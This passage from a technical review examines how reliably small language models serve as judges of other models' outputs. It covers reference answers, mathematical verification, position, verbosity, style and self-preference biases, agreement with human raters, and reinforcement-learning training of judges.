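Krumdick and colleagues report that a small judge with a reference can beat GPT-4o without one on the same responses. When grading single responses, Qwen2.5-7B with an expert reference had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the others. GPT-4o without a reference had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others, but the two judges' figures cover different sets of questions.

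#### What makes a reference useful

The reference answer must be correct, but a human need not have written it. On questions that experts confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers. With no reference, kappa was 0.46. With human references that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake, it fell to 0.21.

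Unchecked references are therefore risky. Of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 contained wrong answers or invalid reasoning. Checking a reference takes an expert's time, but the expert has to do it only once per question, however many models the judge later grades.

References are also less useful for questions without a definite answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question, and the judge checked whether each response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, this raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 67% to 88%. On RewardBench 2, which includes more open-ended requests, it raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 57% to 69% but lowered that of d1-ultra, a much stronger decision model, from 87% to 79%. A judge that is already accurate without a reference can become less accurate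 when it has to match responses to one example. References also helped little with judging long, open-ended reports.

### Wrong answers are the hard part

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct. All eight judges did worse on harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time on grade-school questions (GSM8K) and 51% on competition questions (MATH). Llama-3.1-70B was right 90% and 61% of the time, respectively.

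The four strongest judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. On some easier cases, a weak judge scored about as well as a strong one. When the two MATH solutions ended in the same answer, Gemma 2 2B scored 78% and Llama-3.1-70B 79%, presumably because most such pairs were correct and a judge could do well by approving them. When exactly one solution was correct, Llama-3.1-70B scored 72% and Gemma 2 2B scored 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four verdicts.

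Parameter count only roughly predicted these results. Qwen2.5-14B scored 80% on the MATH pairs with one correct solution, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-72B and 42% for Gemma 2 27B.

When a judge could not tell which solution was right, it seems to have relied partly on style. Judges tended to choose the solution from the model that was better at mathematics overall, and their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had the correct answer. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple linguistic features, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without looking at the reasoning.

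This preference can make a judge look better than it is. Judges consistently identified the better of two models, but using them to choose between individual answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote over the three answers worked better. If a judge can solve a problem, its own answer may be more useful than its choice between other models' answers.

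Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBOARD*, found the same weakness in judges that saw one answer at a time. The judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to MATH questions without reference answers, and about half of GPT-4o-mini's answers were wrong. The best large judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was right 86% of the time on average across algebra, number theory and probability. The best small judge, Gemma 3 12B, was right 74% of the time.

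Almost all of this gap comes from how the two judges handled wrong answers. The published scores imply that both accepted about 97% or 98% of correct answers, but Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 73% of the wrong ones and Gemma 3 12B only 50%. Llama-3.1-8B rejected about 10%, so its overall accuracy of 54% came from approving nearly everything in a set where half the answers were right.

Small judges sometimes beat large ones. The newer Gemma 3 4B rejected 47% of wrong answers, while the older and much larger Llama 3 70B rejected only 30%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-14B rejected 54% of wrong answers, more than any of the large judges listed. But the ARC-Challenge percentages are consistent with only 28 wrong answers, so a lead of one or two answers is weak evidence that one judge is better.

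Bi and colleagues also found that better solvers tended to be better judges. Two clear exceptions were Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, which judged very well but had only average solving scores. The solving scores came from the developers' own reports, so differences in testing may explain some of this.

### What the 89.55% measures

Laddha and colleagues report the most favourable headline result for small judges. Across 64,824 judgements, Phi-4 reached 89.55% accuracy with verdicts of at most ten tokens. They conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models.

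The prompt contained the correct answer and the outputs were at most 1,024 tokens, so a high score shows only that a small model can compare a final answer with a reference. That comparison is useful but much easier than finding a mistake in a long derivation.

The high share of correct answers also inflates the judges' scores. In the most extreme case, the generator Qwen2.5-32B got 95% of the GSM8K questions right, so a judge that always said "correct" would score 95% on those answers. Such a judge would score about 68% over the whole test, based on each generator's accuracy weighted by the size of each question set.

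| Judge | Parameters | Ten-token verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 68% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43% | 66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 90% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 90% | 87% |
| Always "correct" | – | 68% | 68% |

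Phi-4 still did well against this baseline, avoiding about two thirds of the errors that constant approval would produce. Llama-3.2-1B scored below the baseline even when it reasoned. Its ten-token verdicts on GSM8K were right only 32% of the time, although 89% of the answers it judged were correct, so it must have failed to accept most of the correct ones. This cannot be because it was unable to solve the problems, since the prompt contained the right number.

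The headline figure may also be too low. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% after reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute these low scores to the common sense that the questions demand, but the judges could see the correct option and only had to compare it with the one chosen. It is more likely that the program that supplied the labels misread about a fifth of the answers, because a lack of common sense would be unlikely to stop six models at almost the same score. HellaSwag makes up 31% of the full test set, so these errors could account for about six of the ten points that Phi-4 lost.

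Bi and colleagues tested some of the same judges on MATH without showing them the answer, and comparing the two sets of results makes the value of seeing it clearer. Their figures below are averages over three subjects.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct answer in the prompt | Accuracy, no reference | Wrong answers rejected, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 54% | 10% |
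| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 71% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 62% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% | 41% |
| Always "correct" | 63% | 51% | 0% |

The two studies used different generators, prompts and samples of questions, so the exact differences between their results mean little. But those variations alone can't easily explain a gap of 20 points or more for every judge. Llama-3.1-8B looks nearly as good as Phi-4 when it can see the correct answer, but without it is barely better than a judge that approves everything.

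Phi-4 also lost its lead at rating MT-Bench conversations, which have no correct answer to match. It ranked ninth of the 16 judges on that task, but first on correctness and at rating news summaries. One possible reason is that the summary prompt includes the source article, so the judge can check facts against it, while the conversation prompt includes no such material.

#### Size where there is little to solve

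Small judges can also fail at tasks that don't require them to solve a problem. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on eight kinds of judgement. Most concerned undesirable content, such as personal information, instructions for crime or harm to a brand. One person labelled all 534 items.

The researchers dropped seven models, mostly with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, because they often failed to return verdicts in the requested format. They then set a minimum F1 of 0.85 for models of up to 9 billion parameters and 0.9 for larger ones. Of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5-7B passed. Qwen2.5-14B also did well, while Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B scored below 0.9.

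Recognising an instruction for crime does not require working out an answer, so the small models probably failed here for other reasons, such as trouble applying the criterion. Each model's score was also an average over five prompt designs. Averaging lowers the score of a model that works well with only one prompt, even though a user could choose that prompt.

### Judges that reason first

In tests by Laddha and colleagues, letting judges reason before giving a verdict helped most of them on general reasoning questions but not on mathematics. Reasoning first should help small judges if they fail because they cannot solve the problem without working through it.

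Reasoning can even make a small judge worse. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B's score as a judge fell from 96% to 86% when it reasoned. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues report that plausible steps in the working misled the judge, although the prompt told it to ignore them.

Reasoning usually helped judges that had no reference answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They also tested the non-thinking judge with a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table covers the two categories where thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter judge most. "Chat Hard" contains pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart, and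 "Reasoning" covers mathematics and code.

| Judge | Chat Hard: no thinking | Chat Hard: reference | Chat Hard: thinking | Reasoning: no thinking | Reasoning: reference | Reasoning: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45% | 46% | 47% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 70% | 79% | 77% | 86% | 96% |

Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10.5 points on average and took 1.8 times as much computation. Using seven worked examples instead of thinking raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times as much computation, because the judge had to process all the examples before every verdict.

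The smallest judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing on Chat Hard, with or without thinking. It may have preferred responses that only looked better, though unreadable verdicts could also lower the score. It also scored below 50% on safety questions. Giving it a reference answer did not clearly help in any category and lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 64% to 57%. A judge evidently needs some ability before it can benefit from thinking or a correct answer.

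Safety was an exception for the 4-billion-parameter judge as well. Thinking raised its accuracy on safety from 84% to 88%, but a detailed rubric raised it to 95%. A judge cannot work out an organisation's refusal policy by thinking longer, so stating the policy in the prompt helps more.

More recent results show that reasoning can close part of the gap between small and large judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 66% on JudgeBench when it answered at once and 84% with up to 4,000 tokens of thinking, which matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. GPT-5.6 reached 93% when it reasoned too, so the paper is only partly right to attribute the small judge's weakness mainly to a lack of reasoning rather than size. With thinking, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

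*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judging with and without reasoning in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It finds that reasoning has less room to improve larger judges, which already do better than smaller ones without it.

Bi and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from Qwen3's reasoning mode. The mode changed average accuracy across the three MATH subjects by less than two points for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges and lowered it by about three for the 4-billion-parameter one. They prompted every judge to give its reasoning, so even judges with the mode turned off could work through the problem before giving a verdict. This may explain why the mode helped them less than it helped judges that answered at once without it.

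Training a judge on verdicts can replace some of the benefit of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), untrained Qwen3 judges generally agreed more with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger judge, when they reasoned first. Fine-tuning on that judge's preferences raised agreement significantly and made the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges much smaller. However, this is weak evidence that the small judges got better at recognising correct answers, because a model can learn another judge's preferences without improving at that.

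### Separating ability from training mismatch

Most of these results fit both explanations. Stephan and colleagues found that judges do worse on hard mathematics, but hard problems also tend to have longer solutions. Laddha and colleagues gave judges the correct answer and short outputs to check, which largely removes both difficulties, so the high scores in that test don't show which difficulty matters more.

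The benefit of thinking does not show which explanation is right either. Thinking lets the judge try to solve the problem, but it also gives it room to write out its checks, and a judge trained on short answers might do worse partly because it leaves those checks out. Qwen3's thinking mode also comes from training on long reasoning.

The reference experiment by Krumdick and colleagues is the strongest evidence that ability limits small judges more than unfamiliar length does. Adding a correct answer to the prompt raised Phi-4's kappa from −0.08 to 0.75, though it neither changed the judge's training nor shortened the response it had to read. For those responses, the main obstacle was evidently not knowing the answer. But they came from ordinary chat models, not from models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. A judge with a reference can also skip the working and compare final answers,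 so its success does not show that it could have followed a long argument.

*S2J* (2025) finds that solving ability limits judging ability, but also that models often misjudge problems they can solve. Krumdick and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When Qwen2.5-7B judged single responses without a reference, its kappa was only 0.31 on questions it had answered correctly. Training mismatch, persuasive reasoning, position bias or a poor prompt could contribute to these errors. *S2J* tries to reduce them by training the judge with separate rewards for solving the problem and for reaching the right verdict.

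These solvable problems are the best place to look for a training mismatch. Researchers could estimate how often a judge solves each problem, as Zhou and colleagues did with 64 attempts, and keep only those it nearly always gets right. If its accuracy still fell as the solutions got longer, the cause could not be that it was unable to solve the problems. Comparing a copy of the judge trained on short answers with one trained on long answers would then show whether training on short answers made the drop larger.

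The two explanations can also both be true. Training on long worked answers may make a model better at solving problems, and therefore better at judging answers to them. Researchers would need to measure each copy's solving ability as well as its verdicts, because a judge could improve by learning to solve more problems without getting better at reading long outputs.

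## How far verdicts agree with humans, with other judges and with themselves

Judges also make errors on short outputs, so length can't explain all of their errors on long ones. Most studies of judge reliability use answers of ordinary length, and their results give a baseline for how often judges disagree with themselves, each other and humans before length makes the task harder.

### The same judge, asked again

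A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same judge can therefore reach different verdicts on the same two answers. In Yagubyan's trials, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two low-cost OpenAI models, judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions, each giving 50 verdicts per question. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a question matched its most common verdict.

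Most of the instability came from a minority of questions. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, but for 8 of the 29 questions more than 20% did. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict made up only 44% of its replies. A share below half was possible because the model could also call a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers would probably vary less.

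Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, cut the share of differing verdicts from 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to small numerical variations in OpenAI's systems, though position bias could also explain them if the order of the answers still varied. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of the two judges).

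Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict removes some of the randomness. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. Yagubyan describes verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the study has no ground-truth labels, and the majority verdict may itself be wrong.

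A judge can also contradict itself when the format changes. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner between two answers that they had scored almost equally when judging each one separately. The average scores differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found the same problem on 650 questions with six answers each. Models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. Llama-3.1-8B's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 62% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones. For the much stronger GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 78% and 42%. Equal scores presumably cause part of the disagreement, since a judge may give two answers the same score and still prefer one in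 a direct comparison.

### Repeatable but wrong

A judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still agree only weakly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, using the same rubric. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. Yet their scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine human raters. Squaring these correlations shows that the judges' scores account for about 8% and 12% of the variation in the human scores.

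*Reliability without Validity* tests for the same problem on a larger scale, with 21 judges from nine companies and about 541,000 judgements. Of the judges tested for repeatability, Qwen3-8B did best, scoring 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 would mean identical verdicts every time. But when the two answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

The paper calls the combination of high repeatability and severe position bias a "consistency–bias paradox", although a judge that always chose the first answer would have both. Only Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a minority of the judges, crossed the paper's thresholds for both.

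Swapping the order of the answers is a much better check on a judge than repeating the question. Among the 17 judges with published consistency scores on JudgeBench, kappa has a rank correlation of 0.89 with consistency under swapping but only 0.37 with repeatability. Part of the higher correlation is built in, because when a verdict changes after a swap, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 models, those that changed their verdicts more often after a swap made more errors on RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.89) and on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs (0.80). Swapping needs no human labels, but it can't detect a mistake that a judge makes in both orders.

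### Different judges

The two OpenAI judges agreed with each other on 76% of the questions, less often than each agreed with itself. Each judge's verdict was its most common one across 50 trials, so randomness explains little of the disagreement. On about a quarter of the questions, the result depended on which judge was used.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had judges score emotional-support conversations on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. Scores from different judges varied about 15 times as much as repeated scores from one judge, so an evaluator who only reran the same judge would see very little of the uncertainty.

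Vague criteria caused some of this disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rubric so that judges had to count specific things, the spread of scores among strong judges fell by 85%, but Qwen2.5-7B's scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a weak judge can lack an ability that no rubric can supply, though they base this on one small model.

Agreement between judges is also poor evidence that they are right. In Tiwari's study, the two small judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, well above their correlations with people (0.28 and 0.34). If the judges shared only their response to the quality that people saw, their correlation would be about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.1. They must therefore have shared preferences or errors that had little to do with the human ratings.

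### People

The answers that Tiwari's judges scored were extremely short, with a median of 77 characters. They came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards. Neither long outputs nor persuasive reasoning traces can explain the judges' errors. Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average and Qwen nearly 10 points too high. Their agreement with people also depended heavily on the subject:

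| Kind of question | Llama-3-8B: correlation with people | Qwen2.5-7B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Each row covers only 60 answers, so small differences mean little. Qwen2.5-7B is relatively strong in mathematics, so the large gap there fits the idea that a judge needs to be able to solve the problem. Overall, Qwen's lead over Llama is within the margin of error. Both judges are old, and GPT-2's answers differ greatly from those of modern generators, so the exact correlations may not hold for current models.

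Larger and newer judges agree with people more, but how much more depends on how agreement is calculated. On MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* reports raw agreement with people of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, but ties probably cause much of it. The kappas seem to include pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figures leave out, and judges get most of those pairs wrong because they rarely call ties.

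*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs and included ties in both raw agreement and kappa. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was nearly the same as in the other study (0.46 versus 0.45), but its raw agreement was 66% instead of 83%. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is therefore about 20 points, rather than 38, when both cover the same pairs.

The choice of test has an even bigger effect on how well a small judge appears to perform. The table shows kappas from *Reliability without Validity*, which turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer.

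| Judge | MT-Bench (people's preferences) | JudgeBench (correct answers) | RewardBench (chosen over rejected answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Qwen3-8B is close to the best models on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it picks the correct answer only 65% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator with only MT-Bench results might wrongly conclude that a small judge could replace a large one on any task. Reasoning would probably raise Qwen3-8B's JudgeBench score, as it did for other small Qwen models.

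### Position bias

The order of two answers can decide the verdict when the judge sees little difference between them. Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens by showing every pair in both orders. They also had 20 graduate students compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. The table shows the share of pairs on which the verdict changed, including changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Answers of clearly different quality | Answers of similar quality |
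|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

All the judges changed their verdicts much more often when the answers were similar. Older small models did worst. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 82% of the similar pairs, twice as often as the newer and smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of these changes were random, because the judges ran at their default temperatures.

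Feng and colleagues also checked for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They calculated the minimum number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to make the ranking consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on similar answers, that number was 8.9. Of those changes, 8.6 were needed just to fix pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the answers, so circular preferences added very little.

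Soumik concluded instead that position bias is now negligible, but based this on a test with pairs of identical answers, which evidently misses most of the bias. None of the five judges favoured one position by more than 4 percentage points, but two identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie. The same study also showed judges real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so it must have changed its verdict on roughly one pair in six. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no position bias on identical answers, had the second-highest bias of 21 judges on the real pairs in *Reliability without Validity*.

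Recording a tie after contradictory verdicts can also raise or lower accuracy, depending on the test. In Soumik's results, it raised agreement by 1 to 5 points on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, and lowered it by 2 to 11 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

### Verbosity bias

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that prefers them is not necessarily biased. It has a verbosity bias if it still prefers them when the extra text adds nothing. *Reliability without Validity* finds that this bias has almost disappeared, while Soumik finds it strong in some judges and reversed in others. The two studies have five judges in common:

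| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict, *Reliability without Validity* | Preference for padded answers, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

*Reliability without Validity* correlates the difference in length between two ordinary MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. Soumik instead took 50 short answers, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand them from about 64 words to 178 without adding facts, and showed the judge both versions. Soumik's score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one. A judge that never called a tie would score +0.44 if it chose the longer version 72% of the time.

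Soumik's test is more direct because it separates length from content. The correlations in the other study are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 even if length had no effect, but the correlations for all 21 judges were below 0.011. The calculation probably cancels the effect of length, which could happen, for example, if it combined verdicts from both orders without reversing the difference in length.

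Claude's apparent preference for short answers in Soumik's results amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. It disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. With that prompt, Claude scored +0.14 and GPT-4o +0.28. A reader might reasonably prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one, and Soumik did not ask people about these pairs.

All five judges, which are large or commercial models, could recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 good answers to about 40% of their original length, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Tiwari's study offers a little evidence that small judges' scores depend little on length. The correlation between score and length was 0.09 for Llama-3-8B and −0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.16 for the human raters. But the longest of those answers had only 365 characters,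 which leaves little room for padding.

### Style bias

Soumik also tested whether formatting changes the verdict. Each judge compared two versions of an answer with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the verbosity scores, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik calls this the dominant bias in every judge, although Llama's preference for padded answers was slightly stronger.

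The judges may favour markdown partly because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Their preference was strongest in mathematics, coding and factual questions. In creative writing, the scores ranged from +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.45 for GPT-4o, which preferred prose.

Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs to see whether people share the preference. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, so they had no clear shared preference. Two raters are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap between them and the most biased judges is large.

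Style bias could easily distort a comparison between generators, because models differ in how much formatting they use. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal it, since a judge that always prefers the formatted answer will choose it in either position. Soumik tested no small judges, but they may well have the same weakness. In Stephan and colleagues' study of mathematical solutions, which included several small judges, surface features predicted most verdicts.

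### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality justifies. This might happen because the text resembles what the judge would have written, or because the judge shares the generator's mistakes and is less likely to reject a wrong answer it would also have given.

This bias is hard to measure because one family's answers may really be better. Soumik had five judges compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 50 questions. The judges didn't consistently prefer their own family's answers, and the answers may have differed in quality. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written response A to every question, so self-preference could have contributed.

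Human ratings of the same outputs help separate bias from quality. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score images and texts that people had made with the help of GPT or Claude models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 scored work made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points suggests that GPT-5 has a small preference for work made with GPT models, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if it had no such preference.

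These results don't show how strongly a small judge favours outputs from its own model family. A cautious evaluator would still avoid using a Qwen judge to compare a Qwen generator with a Llama one.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

People often disagree about quality, so researchers commonly treat the level of agreement between people as the upper limit for a judge. Morabito and colleagues defend their GPT-5 judge this way. Three people rated 54 results from each of three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to a prospective employer, and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the human average, the same as the average correlation between two people.

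This comparison favours the judge, because an average of three ratings is steadier than one person's rating. If the average correlation between pairs of $k$ raters is $r$, another rater of the same kind should have a correlation with their average of about

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

The third column below applies this formula to the three tasks.

| Task | Two people | One more person and the average of three (expected) | GPT-5 and the average of three |
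|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as another person would on the images, but only about half as well on the two writing tasks. With 54 items per task, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so even these gaps are uncertain. The image result also shows that agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit for a judge, because a judge that captures what raters have in common can agree with their average better than they agree with one another.

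The same study used a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort participants' messages into two types. The model agreed with the majority view of three people much less (kappa 0.27) than the people agreed with each other (kappa 0.51).

Huang, Liu and colleagues make a stronger case that model judges can match people on subjective tasks. They report a reliability of 0.84 for a panel of five judges from different families, compared with a correlation of about 0.45 between human raters. Most of this difference comes from averaging. If the correlation between two raters is $r$, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of $5r/(1+4r)$, so five people whose scores correlate at 0.45 would reach 0.80, about 0.04 below the panel.

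More importantly, the 0.84 measures agreement among models. The judging method's scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with people's own ratings of support conversations, and 0.15 on a measure that handles equal ratings better but usually gives lower values. The researchers argue that human ratings of such conversations are too unstable to serve as the standard. They also tested the rubric on models designed to behave in known ways, and 13 of 16 predictions about the scores were correct. This is better evidence than agreement between judges, because the correct result doesn't depend on another judge's opinion.

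Human ratings can reflect things other than quality. In the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people each worked with one model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. The description affected how useful and intelligent they found the model, even after they had used it for three tasks. Changes in their opinion did not depend on how good the finished work was. However, the participants were rating the model as a whole, and a rater who sees only an anonymous output has no such description to influence them.

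Feng and colleagues also question whether people are a good standard. Human verdicts changed on 33% of similar pairs when the order changed, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. But a different person judged each order, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while Gemini's reflects only its own inconsistency. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed more often than the human ones on both easy and hard pairs.

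The average correlation between pairs of Tiwari's nine human raters was 0.97, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly good or bad. The two small judges' scores followed the human ratings only loosely, and disagreement among the raters was too small to explain this.

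## Ways to get better verdicts from a small model

Since small judges make many errors even on short answers, researchers have looked for ways to improve them without using a bigger model. Some train the judge to reason before it decides. Others take a score from the judge's probabilities or internal activations instead of from what it writes. Still others give the model an easier task than judging, or combine several judges.

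### Training the judge to reason

Instead of imitating example verdicts, a judge trained by reinforcement learning writes its own reasoning and earns a reward that depends on the verdict it reaches. *JudgeLRM* applies this to Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judge reads a question and two answers, reasons, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The training set has 100,000 examples with scores from GPT-4, and the reward has four parts:

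| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if correct, −0.5 if a score is outside the range, −1 for serious errors |
| Winner | 2 if the scores favour the same answer as GPT-4's, −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores match GPT-4's, 0.6 if the winner is right and the scores are off by at most 2 points in total |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the winner is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

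Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 5. A judge that scores them 7 and 4 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that scores them 6 and 7 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several judgements of the same pair and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the judge can learn any way of reasoning that leads to the right scores.

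On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 64% of the time before training, 74% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter judge went from 69% to 71% and 78%. On a test set labelled by GPT-4, as the training data was, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by less than two points for the larger judge and hardly at all for the smaller one. It is encouraging that reinforcement learning had a greater advantage on the unfamiliar test. The paper also reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge outperforms DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. The smaller model had a higher F1 score (75% against 72%), but DeepSeek-R1's raw agreement was slightly higher.

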